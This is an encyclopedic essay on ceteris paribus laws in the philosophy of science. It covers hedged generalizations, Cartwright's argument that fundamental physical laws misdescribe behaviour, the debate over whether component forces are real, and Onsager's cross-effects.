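# Ceteris paribus laws and regularities that hold only in shielded conditions

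## Laws that hold only when nothing interferes

A ceteris paribus law is a generalization that people hold to be true only "other things being equal", as the Latin roughly means, or only if nothing interferes. Every science has candidates, such as the claims that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, that a rise in demand raises the price, and that planets move in ellipses. People who rely on these claims know they have exceptions. Philosophers disagree about what such statements mean, whether anyone can test them, and how far such laws extend into fundamental physics. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, has argued since the 1980s that even the laws of fundamental physics hold only in special conditions, and that regular behaviour comes from stable, shielded arrangements. Her critics answer that physics already has laws without exceptions.

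### What philosophers expected of a law

Until the second half of the twentieth century, philosophers of science mostly agreed on what a law of nature had to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), a law had to be true, universal and contingent (not settled by logic alone), and it had to support counterfactual claims about what would have happened in cases that never arose. The standard examples were Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and the Schrödinger equation, which describes how a quantum system changes over time.

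The last requirement is needed because a statement can be true and universal without being a law. Dretske's *Laws of Nature* (1977) describes the view that natural laws are universal truths as a traditional empiricist doctrine that most empiricists had to qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares two statements, that no gold sphere is a mile wide and that no uranium sphere is. Both are true as far as anyone knows, and neither mentions a particular time or place. But uranium's critical mass rules out a mile-wide sphere, while the only obstacle to a gold one is that nobody has enough gold. In Maudlin's *A Modest Proposal*, support means that someone who accepts it as a law that all Fs are Gs will generally also accept that, had some other thing been an F, it would have been a G. People accept this inference for the uranium statement but not for the gold one.

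A strict law holds without exception, but most useful generalizations do not. Mendel's law of segregation describes how the two copies of a gene separate when an organism forms its sex cells, but sometimes they separate differently. Ecologists relate the number of species S on an island to its area A by the formula S = cA^z, where c and z are constants for the group of species and the islands, but some islands do not fit. In such cases, every condition the law mentions is met and the expected result still does not occur. Scientists nevertheless use these generalizations to explain, to predict, and to work out what would happen if they changed something.

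That is awkward for anyone who thinks that explaining an event means bringing it under a law. Woodward (2000) sets out the dilemma in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. Most people believe that sciences such as biology and economics sometimes explain things, but the generalizations of these sciences fail the usual tests for lawhood. One could conclude that these sciences explain nothing, which few will accept. One could deny that explanation needs laws, as Woodward does. Or one could relax the demand for strictness and allow hedged laws, which have a stated or implied clause limiting them to cases without interference. Those who choose this last option need to give an account of that clause.

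### What "other things being equal" can mean

Hooke's law, which Robert Hooke introduced in 1678, is a good example because the physics is simple and the exceptions are familiar. According to EBSCO's *Hooke's law*, a spring's extension is directly proportional to the force on it, as long as the spring stays within its elastic limit (the point past which it no longer springs back fully). Ignoring direction, F = kx, where F is the force, x the extension and k the stiffness of the spring. If a spring has a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a weight of 5 newtons (about half a kilogram) extends it by 5/100 of a metre, or 5 cm. A weight of 10 newtons extends it by 10 cm.

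The spring deforms permanently if it is overloaded. Heating it softens the metal, and if the stiffness fell to 90 newtons per metre, the same 5-newton weight would stretch the spring by about 5.6 cm. If a coil is jammed against a nail, the spring may not stretch at all. So the statement "whenever a 5-newton weight hangs from this spring, it stretches 5 cm" is false. Heat and the nail are disturbing factors, which are things the statement does not mention that can prevent the stated result.

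The obvious repair is to add "other things being equal", but that phrase covers two different conditions, which Schurz (2002) distinguishes in *Ceteris paribus laws*. An exclusive hedge requires disturbing factors to be absent, whereas a comparative hedge requires only that other factors stay constant as one thing changes. Suppose somebody pulls down on the spring with a steady force of 2 newtons while the 5-newton weight hangs there, so the spring stretches 7 cm. The exclusive version of the law, on which a 5-newton weight produces a 5 cm stretch if nothing else interferes, does not apply. The comparative version, on which adding 1 newton to the weight and keeping everything else the same stretches the spring 1 cm further, still holds, since the extension goes from 7 cm to 8 cm.

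"Everything else" here covers only the factors that the weight does not itself influence. A heavier weight also widens the gaps between the coils, and if we held those gaps constant, the spring could not stretch.

A comparative hedge is not always enough, either. Keep the spring jammed throughout and add a newton. The jam is perfectly constant, and the extra newton does nothing. Keep the spring hot throughout, at the reduced stiffness of 90 newtons per metre, and the extra newton adds 1.1 cm instead of 1 cm. The difference between these cases and the steady pull shows up if one writes the extension as

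x = (F + P) / k(T),

where P is the other pull and k(T) is the stiffness at temperature T. An increase ΔF in the weight then produces an increase of ΔF / k(T) in the extension. P has dropped out, but T has not. The two pulls simply add, whereas temperature changes how much each newton achieves. Schurz proved a general result of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports: a comparative law holds whatever the values of the other factors exactly when the causes do not interact, in a technical sense that Schurz defines. In moderately complex systems causes usually do interact. Most comparative laws therefore need an exclusive hedge as well, to keep out the circumstances in which the relation breaks down, and this is one reason why philosophers have worried mainly about the exclusive kind.

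### Testing a law without listing the other factors

Randomized experiments can test a comparative hedge, even though it refers to all the other factors and nobody knows all of them. Suppose a workshop has 200 springs of the same make, some warm, some rusty, and one in ten jammed, and nobody has checked which are which. A coin toss decides whether each spring gets a 5-newton or a 6-newton weight. Because the coin has nothing to do with heat, rust, jamming, or any condition that no one has thought of, each condition will be about equally common in the two groups, with any difference due to chance. If the springs with the 6-newton weight stretch further on average, by more than chance would explain, the extra newton is responsible. Medical trials work the same way. The experimenters do not need to know everything that affects recovery, because random assignment spreads those factors roughly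 evenly between the patients who get the drug and those who do not.

If the jammed springs do not move at all and the rest behave perfectly, the first group stretches 4.5 cm on average and the second 5.4 cm. The difference is 0.9 cm, whereas Hooke's law gives 1 cm for a free spring. Randomizing has balanced the jams between the groups but not removed them, so the result supports "more weight, more stretch" only for this population of springs, and a workshop with more jams would give a different figure. Testing the exclusive version still requires finding the jammed springs and setting them aside.

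Changing one factor can also unintentionally change another. If the 6-newton weights had been sitting by the stove, the second group would be warmer as well as more heavily loaded. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pupils may do better under a new teaching method merely because its novelty motivates their teachers. Woodward's definition of an intervention rules out such cases by requiring that it affect the outcome only through the variable under study. A drug trial violates this requirement if patients learn that they are getting the drug and feel better because they know it.

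### Can one write the hedge out?

An exclusive hedge is definite if a finite list of conditions can replace it, and indefinite if no such list can. For the spring, the list might be that the load is below the elastic limit, the temperature is 20 °C, and nothing is touching the coils. If that list were complete, "every spring of this kind that carries 5 newtons and meets these conditions stretches 5 cm" would be a strict law, and "other things being equal" would just be an abbreviation for the list. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) attribute definite hedges to laziness, because we could state the conditions but choose not to. In their view, a hedge is interesting only if nobody could spell it out even with the best possible knowledge, because the conditions form an indefinitely large set. Ignorance of the conditions is not enough, since further research might supply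 them.

Marc Lange, another philosopher of science, thought there were hedges of that kind in physics. The law of thermal expansion relates the change in a metal bar's length to the change in its temperature. Lange argued that a full statement of the law would need an endless list of conditions, such as that nobody is hammering on one end and that no rigid casing encloses four of the six sides. Earman and colleagues reply that the list is endless only for someone who refuses to use the vocabulary of physics, which can replace it with the single condition that no external stresses act on the boundary of the bar.

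The same move deals with many of the things that can interfere with the spring. Nails, ice, sticky tape and a child pulling on the spring all exert outside forces, and one clause can exclude outside forces other than those from the load and the support. Changes in the metal itself are harder to exclude. Rust, fatigue and acid all alter the stiffness, but requiring that "the stiffness is still 100 newtons per metre" would assume the result the law is meant to predict, because stiffness is the ratio of force to extension. A better condition would describe the structure of the steel. Whether a finite description would be enough is a question about the physics of metals, which analysing the phrase "other things being equal" cannot answer.

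Outside physics, it looks harder to list every exception to a law. Birds can fly, other things being equal, but penguins, birds with broken wings and birds in oil slicks can't, and any finite list of exclusions seems to leave out further exceptions. Schurz considers indefinite exclusive laws, which rule out interfering factors without fully specifying them, almost vacuous because they come close to the claim that something happens unless it doesn't. Schurz considers the other kinds of hedged law testable, including "normic" laws, which describe what normally happens and allow exceptions. The claim about birds may be better read as a normic law.

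### From silver mines to the philosophy of physics

The phrase "ceteris paribus" is much older than this debate. Cicero used a version of it in a non-technical sense, and it appears in scholastic writing on economic questions from 1295 onwards. In the 1590s, the Spanish theologian Luis de Molina wrote that the more money there is in a place, the less it will buy there, other things being equal (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ceteris Paribus Laws* reproduces the passage). William Petty was probably the first to use the Latin phrase in an English publication, a 1662 treatise on taxes. He reasoned that if a man can bring an ounce of silver from Peru to London in the time it takes to produce a bushel of corn, one is the natural price of the other. If new mines yield two ounces for the same effort, corn at ten shillings a bushel is as cheap as it used to be at five, "caeteris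 paribus". Nineteenth-century writers often quoted the passage, according to Conversable Economist's *Alfred Marshall and the Origin of Ceteris Paribus* (2016). After John Stuart Mill had described economics as the study of one cause at a time, Alfred Marshall made the phrase standard among economists.

Philosophers of science came to the problem through prediction. On a widely held view, scientists predict an event by deducing it from laws and a description of the initial conditions. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had worked out this view for explanation in 1948. Canfield and Lehrer (1961), in *A Note on Prediction and Deduction*, argued that if it were accurate, scientific prediction would be impossible. Their example was the law that a thread breaks when it carries more weight than its tensile strength allows. One can deduce from the law and the load that a thread will break, but it will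 not break if a magnet is holding up the weight. One can add "and there is no magnet" to the law, but other things might also keep the thread from breaking, and Canfield and Lehrer held that the list of conditions to rule out has no end. Almost nobody contested the argument for several years, as Coffa's *Deductive Predictions* (1968) observed before disputing it.

In 1970 Imre Lakatos used the same difficulty to argue against the idea that scientists give up a theory once the facts contradict it. His essay, in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, imagines a physicist who uses Newton's theory to calculate a planet's path and finds that the planet departs from it. Instead of rejecting Newton, the physicist proposes that an unseen second planet is disturbing the first. Telescopes find no second planet, so perhaps a cloud of dust hides it. A satellite finds no cloud,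 so perhaps a magnetic field disturbed the instruments. Newton's theory survives each time because the observation contradicts only the combination of the theory and the assumption that nothing else is at work. Lakatos thought such clauses were "not exceptions, but the rule in science". The imaginary case shows that a stubborn physicist could keep defending the theory this way, but not that it would be reasonable to do so. It also leaves open whether the assumption that nothing else is at work is part of Newton's law or an extra premise that the physicist adds when applying the law to this planet.

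In the 1980s, Jerry Fodor and Cartwright took up these laws for different reasons. Fodor wanted to defend psychology, whose generalizations about what people do, given their beliefs and desires, plainly have exceptions but, Fodor insisted, are still informative. Cartwright was interested in how physics explains things, and used Snell's law as one example. The law gives the angle at which light bends as it passes from one medium into another, but it is true only of isotropic media, whose optical properties are the same in every direction, and most media are not isotropic. Cartwright argued that such laws are false if stated without qualification, and that once qualified they cover only a few of the cases physicists use them to explain.

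By the end of the century, some philosophers were treating hedged laws as the normal case. Earman and colleagues quote Peter Lipton's remark that "Most laws are ceteris paribus (CP) laws". In the earlier article *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, Earman and Roberts (1999) attributed this view to what they called a misguided egalitarianism, which holds that if biology and economics have only hedged laws and are not second-class sciences, then physics must have only hedged laws too. They rejected that conclusion because they thought physics could differ from economics without economics being inferior. On their view, Kepler's ellipses are not a law. The ellipses follow from genuine laws plus the assumption that only two bodies exist, and the exceptions come from that assumption.

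Hooke's law could presumably be treated the same way, as derived from deeper laws for a spring in suitable conditions. But those deeper laws also supplied the conditions that replaced the hedge on the spring. Mechanics allowed nails and ice to count as outside forces, and specifying when the steel is in the right state would require the physics of metals. If the deeper laws are strict, the hedge on the spring is, at least in principle, an abbreviation for those conditions. If they too hold only when nothing interferes, they need a hedge of their own, and the question becomes whether any law of physics can do without one.

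## The argument that fundamental laws misdescribe what happens

In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* (1983), Cartwright argued that even the law of gravitation is false as stated, and that adding a qualification to make it true leaves it of little use. She was challenging the common assumption that laws of nature describe how things actually behave, which she named the facticity view of laws. She thought this view suited much of biology. For example, she quotes a textbook's statement that American knife fish hide by day under river banks or among roots and emerge only at night. This describes what knife fish do, even if a few come out early. She argued that the fundamental laws of physics, by contrast, do not describe what anything does, even for the most part.

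Cartwright argued that even a physicist who accepts all of classical physics must regard the law of gravitation, taken as a description, as false. She did not doubt that electrons exist, and her argument is different from the familiar point that scientists keep replacing their theories. She did believe that every precise law in physics has known failures, but she set that point aside in a companion essay, *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*.

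### Gravity and charge in the same pair of bodies

Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force have the same form:

F = G m₁m₂ / r² (gravitation)

F = k q₁q₂ / r² (electricity)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, q₁ and q₂ their charges, r the distance between them, and G and k constants. Masses always attract. Charges attract if they have opposite signs and repel if they have the same sign.

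In a hydrogen atom, the electron and the proton attract each other in both ways. To compare the two forces, divide one formula by the other. The distance cancels, which leaves

k e² / (G mₑmₚ) ≈ (2.3 × 10^-28) / (1.0 × 10^-67) ≈ 2 × 10^39,

where e is the size of the charge on each particle and mₑ and mₚ are their masses. Anyone who used the law of gravitation to work out the force between them would get an answer 10^39 times too small.

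Cartwright concluded that neither Coulomb's law nor the law of gravitation is even approximately true. That is too strong for some pairs of bodies. Coulomb's law is almost perfect inside the atom, where gravity changes the total force by less than one part in 10^39, and the law of gravitation is nearly right for the Earth and the Sun. But neither law is even roughly right for all the bodies it covers, and in some cases both fail badly. Two one-kilogram balls, a metre apart in otherwise empty space, attract each other gravitationally with a force of 6.7 × 10^-11 newtons. If each ball carries about 540 million surplus electrons, they also repel each other electrically with the same strength. The total force on each ball is then zero, but each law on its own gives a force of 6.7 × 10^-11 newtons.

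### Three versions of the law

Cartwright took her wording of the law from the physicist Richard Feynman, who stated that two bodies exert a force on each other that varies inversely as the square of the distance and directly as the product of their masses. If "a force" means the actual force between them, this unqualified version is false of the charged balls and, at least slightly, of any other pair of charged bodies.

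The natural way to repair the law is to say that two bodies attract each other with a force of Gm₁m₂/r² *if no forces other than gravitational ones are at work*. Cartwright was willing to call this version true. But it does not apply to the charged balls, so it cannot help explain why they stay put. Physicists want the law of gravitation precisely for situations in which several forces act at once.

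The same treatment works even less well for Coulomb's law. Two neutral rocks come close to meeting the condition that only gravity acts between them, but no pair of charged bodies meets the condition that only the electric force does, because every charged body we know of also has mass. Keil's *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie* presents a more general form of this objection, which Geoffrey Joseph raised in 1980. If each law describes a world in which its own force is the only one, then no possible world satisfies the conditions of two such laws at once, yet one would expect the laws of nature to all hold in the actual world.

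Earman, Glymour and Mitchell's *Editorial* (2002) to a journal issue on these laws reports that the philosophers Elgin and Sober found some use for the hedged version. "If only gravity acts, the force is Gm₁m₂/r²" is logically equivalent to "if the force is not Gm₁m₂/r², something besides gravity is acting". The charged balls meet the condition of the second statement, so one can correctly infer that another force is present. But one cannot infer what that force is or how strong it is, so Cartwright's complaint about explanation remains unanswered.

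The remaining option is to say that the law concerns only *the force due to gravity*, which is one component of the total. The balls then attract each other with 6.7 × 10^-11 newtons because of their masses and repel each other with 6.7 × 10^-11 newtons because of their charges, and the two forces add up to zero. Read this way, the law needs no hedge and applies to the balls as well as to the rocks. Most people who have taken a physics course would probably say that this is what the law meant all along. Cartwright rejected this reading because she thought that only the total force is real and that physicists add the components only on paper. If she is right, the component version describes forces that do not exist. She thought it could still be true if read as a statement about the powers bodies have, but that means giving up the facticity view.

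### Truth against explanatory power

One might think that physicists could avoid the trouble by writing a single law for bodies with both mass and charge:

F = (k q₁q₂ − G m₁m₂) / r²,

where a positive result means that the bodies repel each other. This gives zero for the balls and the right answer for the hydrogen atom. Cartwright called such combinations "super laws" and had several things to say against relying on them. Often nobody has one. Even where there is one, it may explain very little, as when someone asks why the quail in the garden bobs its head and hears that all quails do. And a good combined law still leaves out part of the story. To explain why the balls stay put, one says that gravity pulls them together exactly as hard as their charges push them apart. That explanation uses the two laws separately, each in the form it would have if it were the only one.

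She located the trade-off between truth and explanatory power here. Following John Stuart Mill, she called this kind of explanation the composition of causes. It explains something complicated as the joint result of simpler causes, each with its own law, and it works only if each law keeps the same form in combination as it has alone. To explain the balls, then, the law of gravitation has to give a force of 6.7 × 10^-11 newtons. In Cartwright's view, the law cannot also be true of the balls, because it would then have to give zero, the force that actually occurs.

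Cartwright's other example came from her own garden. Camellias grow well in rich soil, but their roots cannot tolerate heat. She planted hers in composted manure that was still warm, and many of them died. She was as sure that the heat had killed them as one is of most matters of fact. Yet there is no law that camellias in hot, rich soil die, since some of them thrive. Her explanation rests on two hedged generalizations that support opposite predictions, and she could give it without knowing any law that covered the case.

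### Why engineers' rules fit better

According to Cartwright, the laws that do describe behaviour are mostly unglamorous. An engineer she knew estimated that the methods of statistical mechanics then available, which derive the behaviour of matter from that of its particles, could not treat 90 per cent of engineering systems. Engineers instead use older, simpler rules such as Fick's law, from 1855, under which a substance diffuses through a mixture at a rate proportional to how steeply its concentration changes.

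Fick's law has exceptions too. If the temperature of the mixture is also uneven, the temperature difference drives an additional flow (the Soret effect). Engineers add a correction for this particular combination of causes, but no general recipe produces the right correction for every other combination. So the rules describe behaviour well because people have adjusted them to particular situations. Cartwright thought nature was best described by a great many such rules rather than by a few basic principles. She also admitted that her contrast between physics and other sciences was too simple, because some laws of physics do state facts and some explanatory laws in biology do not.

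Keil points out that every condition added to make a law fit its cases shrinks the range of cases the law covers. At the extreme, the result is a true statement whose conditions occur once in the lifetime of the universe. Engineers stop well short of that, but their accuracy comes from the same narrowing that made the hedged law of gravitation so unhelpful.

### Snell's law

In symbols, Snell's law for the bending of light is

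sin θ / sin θₜ = n₂ / n₁

The incoming and transmitted rays make angles θ and θₜ with a line perpendicular to the surface. The index n of each material is the speed of light in a vacuum divided by its speed in that material. A ray that passes from air into ordinary glass (n about 1.5) at 30 degrees continues at about 19.5 degrees.

Cartwright found the law stated without qualification on page 21 of Miles Klein's textbook *Optics*. Some 500 pages later, Klein derives it from the full theory of electromagnetism and restricts it to isotropic materials. Cartwright calls this restricted version the refined law. Anisotropic materials generally transmit two rays, which is why print looks double through a calcite crystal. Adding "for the most part" would not make the statement on page 21 true, because most materials are anisotropic.

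Physicists keep the inaccurate law partly because it is convenient for teaching, but Cartwright thought they also had a scientific reason. In a nearly isotropic material, the two rays lie close together and close to the angle that Snell's law gives. By keeping the inaccurate law, physicists signal that one may explain these angles in the same way as in glass, although the refined law does not cover them. Someone who thinks all explanation depends on true laws could reply that physicists are betting on an undiscovered law that gives nearly the same angles. Cartwright objected that we cannot explain anything with a law we cannot state or test.

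Her objection is strong for the period before physicists had the full electromagnetic theory, as she recognised. With that theory, they can state the missing condition and work out what happens when a material does not meet it. Snell's law is therefore a good example of a useful law that is false as usually stated, but it is much weaker evidence that fundamental laws are false, because a more fundamental law accounts for its exceptions.

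### Where the false prediction comes from

Earman and colleagues argue that Cartwright blames the law of gravitation for a mistake that somebody makes later on, when applying it. The two balls show how this can happen. Suppose a physicist does not know about the surplus electrons and wants to predict how the balls will move. She takes the gravitational force from Newton's law, assumes that no other force acts, and puts the result into Newton's second law. For each ball, with mass m and acceleration a,

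m a = G m² / r², directed towards the other ball.

This is an equation of motion, a differential equation that one can solve to find where the balls will be at any later time. According to its solution, the balls collide after a little over a day, but in fact they never move.

The law of gravitation contains no time variable, so on its own it cannot yield a prediction about motion, true or false. The physicist also needed a premise about this particular pair of balls, that they carry no net charge. That premise was false, and no law required her to assume it. If she measures the charge q on each ball and starts again, she gets

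m a = (G m² − k q²) / r² = 0,

which is correct. The gravitational term is the same in both equations. Earman and colleagues say that people often mistake equations of motion and their solutions for laws, and then conclude that laws need hedges. Like Kepler's ellipses, the "law" of free fall depends on an extra assumption, in this case that there is no air resistance, and it is not a law of nature that there is none. One could say the same of Snell's law and the assumption that the material is isotropic.

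Keil similarly distinguishes laws of succession, which state which events follow which, from laws that relate quantities to one another. A law of succession might state that a breadcrumb dropped from one metre will hit the ground at a certain speed. Air resistance makes that false, and so does a seagull that catches the breadcrumb in mid-air. The seagull doesn't refute the law of gravitation, because that law only relates force to mass and distance. Keil thinks Cartwright is right about laws of succession, which all have exceptions, but wrong to extend her charge to all laws.

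### What each side has to concede

Cartwright cannot use the failed prediction as evidence against the law of gravitation, since the false premise about charge is enough to explain the failure. She also seems to have been less confident about gravity than her argument suggests. In *For Fundamentalism*, a defence of exceptionless laws, Hoefer reports that Cartwright readily conceded in conversation that such laws look most plausible for gravity, although she remained sceptical even there.

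Earman and colleagues must concede that the law of gravitation does not, by itself, describe how any body moves, which is much of what Cartwright claimed. Keil concludes that the two sides differ mainly in emphasis, since Cartwright is surprised that fundamental laws do not describe regular behaviour, while Earman and colleagues think nobody should have expected them to.

That seems right about motion, but Cartwright's original example was about force. She first objected that the law of gravitation gives the wrong force between charged bodies, and the absence of a time variable does not answer that objection. If "force" means total force, the law is wrong about the charged balls at every instant, whether or not anyone predicts where they will go. Earman and colleagues can call the law true without qualification only because they take it to be about component forces, which they argue are real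 and in many cases measurable. Keil's remark that charged bodies do not falsify the law depends on the same reading.

If component forces exist, the trade-off also disappears, at least for gravity and charge. The law gives 6.7 × 10^-11 newtons for the balls, which is the figure the explanation needs, and on this view it truly describes a real force. The two motionless balls are pulling and pushing on each other all the time, whereas Cartwright holds that there is no force between them.

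## How causes combine and whether component forces are real

Mill would have disagreed with Cartwright about the two motionless balls. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, he held that when two causes cancel out, each still has its full effect according to its own law. He used the term "composition of causes" for cases where the joint effect of several causes equals the sum of the effects they would have had separately. Weight is a simple example, since a chemical compound weighs as much as its elements do together.

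Many other properties of compounds do not add up like this. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the taste of lead plus the taste of acetic acid. Mill thought this explained why mechanics was a deductive science and chemistry was not. Someone who knows what each force does alone can calculate what any combination will do, whereas chemists had to mix the substances and see. Mill called the new laws that apply in such cases "heteropathic". He regarded them as exceptions and hoped that chemists would one day find principles for deriving them. Physicists can now calculate many properties of water from quantum mechanics, but not by adding the properties of hydrogen to those of oxygen.

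### Two pulls on a puck

Suppose a 1-kilogram puck rests on frictionless ice. One person pulls it east with 3 newtons and another pulls it north with 4. Forces are vectors, which means that they have a direction as well as a size. To add them, one draws the two arrows end to end and measures from start to finish:

total force = √(3² + 4²) = 5 newtons, about 53° north of east.

The puck accelerates at 5 metres per second per second and travels 2.5 metres in the first second. It ends up 1.5 metres further east and 2 metres further north, which is exactly how far each pull would have moved it alone.

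The rule for adding the arrows that represent forces is a separate law, since neither the law of gravitation nor Coulomb's law implies it. Today's textbooks simply state the rule, but Marc Lange's *A Tale of Two Vectors* (2009) describes a largely forgotten dispute about why forces add this way.

If the two people instead pull in opposite directions with 5 newtons each, the total force is zero and the puck stays where it is. Mill compared such cases to a reservoir that a stream fills as fast as a drain empties it. We can confirm that the drain is having its full effect by catching the water that leaves, but nothing comparable leaves the puck. Cartwright objected that, on Mill's view, the pulls have caused the puck to move several feet to the left and several feet to the right, although it has not moved. She also argued that an object that moves north-east the whole time never travels due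 north, so a northward motion cannot be part of its motion.

This objection concerns motions, and Jessica Wilson (2009) pointed out in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces* that forces could be parts of a total force even if the motions they cause are not parts of the total motion. However, Wilson does not think component forces are parts of the total force, because a component can be larger than the total and point in a different direction. For example, each 5-newton pull on the motionless puck is larger than the total force, which is zero.

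Cartwright thought the carbon atom was a clearer case. In its ground state it has five energy levels, which physicists explain in stages. The electrical forces alone would give three levels. An interaction between each electron's spin and its orbital motion then splits the lowest of these into three, making five. The original lowest level is not one of the five, so it cannot be part of the actual result. The example rules out adding up the levels, but physicists do add the energy terms for each interaction and then calculate the levels from the total.

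### Can all the forces be real?

The philosopher Lewis Creary proposed a similar two-step structure for forces in 1981. He distinguished laws of causal influence, such as Coulomb's law, which state what forces are present, from laws of causal action, which state what those forces do together. For the puck, the law of action is Newton's second law, which Creary read as stating that all the forces on a body jointly produce the acceleration that a single force equal to their vector sum would produce. On this reading, the 3-newton and 4-newton pulls are real, and the 5-newton total is only a step in the calculation. Cartwright admitted that Creary "may well be right about resultant and component forces", but her main doubt was whether the scheme would work outside mechanics.

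They agreed that the pulls and the total could not all be real, and Wilson explained why. By the second law, a 5-newton force is enough to cause the puck's acceleration, and so are the two pulls together. If all three forces exist and the total is distinct from the pulls, the puck's motion has two complete causes, each of which makes the other redundant. Andreas Hüttemann raised a related problem. The second law requires adding up all the forces on a body, so if the total counts as a further force, the sum comes to 10 newtons and the predicted acceleration is twice the real one.

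Wilson's solution is to deny that component forces exist. The usual form of the second law, F = ma, includes only one force, and people who are slowly losing a tug of war feel themselves pulled one way. Wilson then has to explain what the law of gravitation describes when other forces are present. One suggestion is that it holds only when gravity acts more or less alone, but still helps to explain mixed cases because further laws connect them to the simple ones. Another is that it describes a stable disposition, which appears as a force when nothing else is acting and as something else otherwise. Olivier Massin objects in *The Composition of Forces* that this "something else" remains obscure.

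Massin accepts that the component forces and the total force are both real, but denies that they are separate things. On this view, which Massin calls residualism, the total force is whatever remains of the components once opposing forces have cancelled. Suppose gravity pulls a falling apple down with 1 newton and air resistance pushes it up with 0.4. Then 0.4 newtons of the gravitational force cancels against the air resistance, and the remaining 0.6 newtons, which is still gravitational, causes the acceleration. The acceleration therefore doesn't have two complete causes, and the total is not an extra force. Massin also wants the account to assign blame. If Tybalt pushes Romeo towards a cliff with 20 newtons while Juliet pulls him back with 10, only Tybalt's force causes the fatal step, and Massin argues that this result cannot be derived from the rival accounts.

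The view is less natural for forces at an angle. Massin would split the puck's eastward pull into 1.8 newtons along the line of travel and 2.4 across it, and the northward pull into 3.2 along and 2.4 across. The two crosswise parts cancel, and the parts along the line of travel add up to 5 newtons. But if the northward pull rises to 8 newtons, the eastward pull splits into about 1.1 along the new line of travel and 2.8 across it, although the person pulling east has changed nothing. Massin considers saying that the body breaks the original forces into new ones, in which case the 3-newton pull no longer exists.

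The argument from redundant causes shows that the total force cannot be one more force alongside its components. It does not show whether to reject the total force or the components, and Creary and Massin both avoid the redundancy while keeping component forces.

### What a scale measures

Cartwright later suggested that component forces do not really occur because nobody can measure them. Earman and colleagues replied that an ordinary scale measures one. When a cup weighing 2 newtons sits on a scale, the total force on the cup is about zero, because the scale pushes up as hard as gravity pulls down. The scale still reads 2 newtons, so it is not measuring the total.

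The scale responds to the cup's push on it, which equals the gravitational force only while the cup is not accelerating. If the cup and scale are in a lift that starts to rise, the reading goes up although gravity has not changed. A scale in free fall reads zero, as Massin notes. The reading therefore gives the gravitational force only by inference. But the push is a component force too, so the example still counts against Cartwright's claim.

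Malcolm Forster (1988), in *Unification, Explanation, and the Composition of Causes in Newtonian Mechanics*, considered a similar cup on a table. The cup does not accelerate, which is compatible with a 2-newton pull down and a 2-newton push up, but equally with 20 newtons each way. Forster took Cartwright to be arguing that we should believe only in causes whose size we can work out from the effect, which would exclude both component forces. He answered that scientists estimate a quantity such as mass from one range of phenomena and check the figure against others, rather than inferring forces from single events. If gravity pulled this cup with 20 newtons rather than 2, the cup would accelerate ten times as fast as other falling objects once someone took the table away.

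Cartwright could reply that the fall shows only what gravity does when it acts alone, which she never disputed. The scale is harder to dismiss, because its spring is compressed *while* the cup is sitting there. The total force on every piece of the compressed spring is zero, but the same is true of a spring with no load, so the total forces at that moment cannot explain the difference between them. Massin can explain the difference, because on his view opposing forces that prevent each other from causing acceleration produce stress instead.

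Wilson discusses a similar case, in which two evenly matched arm-wrestlers strain against each other without moving. The total force on each hand is zero, just as it was before the contest, yet both wrestlers now feel pressure. Wilson replies that the difference could lie in how the parts of their hands are arranged and in their potential energy. That may be so, but the rate at which potential energy changes with position gives a force, so this reply seems to keep most of what Wilson wanted to remove. *Forces in a true and physical sense*, a later response to Wilson and Massin, argues that physical interactions such as pushes and pulls are a better guide to which forces are real than actual accelerations are. By that standard, two real forces act on the motionless puck.

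The case for component forces is therefore fairly strong in classical mechanics. However, everyone in this dispute predicts the same motion for the puck, because everyone uses the same rule for adding forces. Without such a rule, we could not predict where the puck will go even if we knew everything about each force.

### When heat and matter flow together

Cartwright suspected that classical mechanics might be the only discipline in which a general rule of this kind is always available. The carbon atom suggests that quantum mechanics has one too, since physicists can add energy terms for other combinations of interactions in the same way. Her main evidence came from the flow of heat and matter. Fick's law for diffusion in one direction is

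J = −D ∂c/∂x,

where J is the flow of a dissolved substance, c its concentration, x the position and D a coefficient that depends on the mixture. The minus sign means that the substance flows from high concentration to low. If the temperature T also varies, the Soret effect adds a second term, which for a dilute solution is

J = −D ∂c/∂x − D′c ∂T/∂x.

The two terms can cancel. *The mesoscopic foundations of non equilibrium thermodynamics and the arrow of time* (2026) describes the resulting steady state, in which the temperature difference separates the substances as fast as ordinary diffusion mixes them. If D′/D is 0.002 per degree, a temperature difference of 10 degrees maintains a concentration difference of about 2 per cent. Fick's law by itself predicts a flow, but there is no net flow, much as there is no net force on the charged balls.

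Lars Onsager published a general treatment of such cross-effects in 1931. It pairs each flow with a driving force and lets every force contribute to every flow:

J₁ = L₁₁X₁ + L₁₂X₂ (matter)

J₂ = L₂₁X₁ + L₂₂X₂ (heat)

*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives the forces as X₁ = −∂(μ/T)/∂x and X₂ = ∂(1/T)/∂x, where μ is the chemical potential, which rises with concentration. L₁₁ corresponds to Fick's law and L₂₂ to ordinary heat conduction. L₁₂ gives the Soret effect, and L₂₁ gives the reverse, the Dufour effect, in which a concentration difference drives a flow of heat. Onsager's central result is that L₁₂ = L₂₁, so measuring one effect is enough to predict the other. The two are equal because the laws governing the molecules are the same forwards and backwards in time, as *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) explains.

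Cartwright concluded that the approach was a collection of ad hoc techniques. She relied on the physicist Clifford Truesdell, who complained that the theory's principle for pairing forces with flows gave the wrong pairs even in simple cases, so physicists had to use their imagination.

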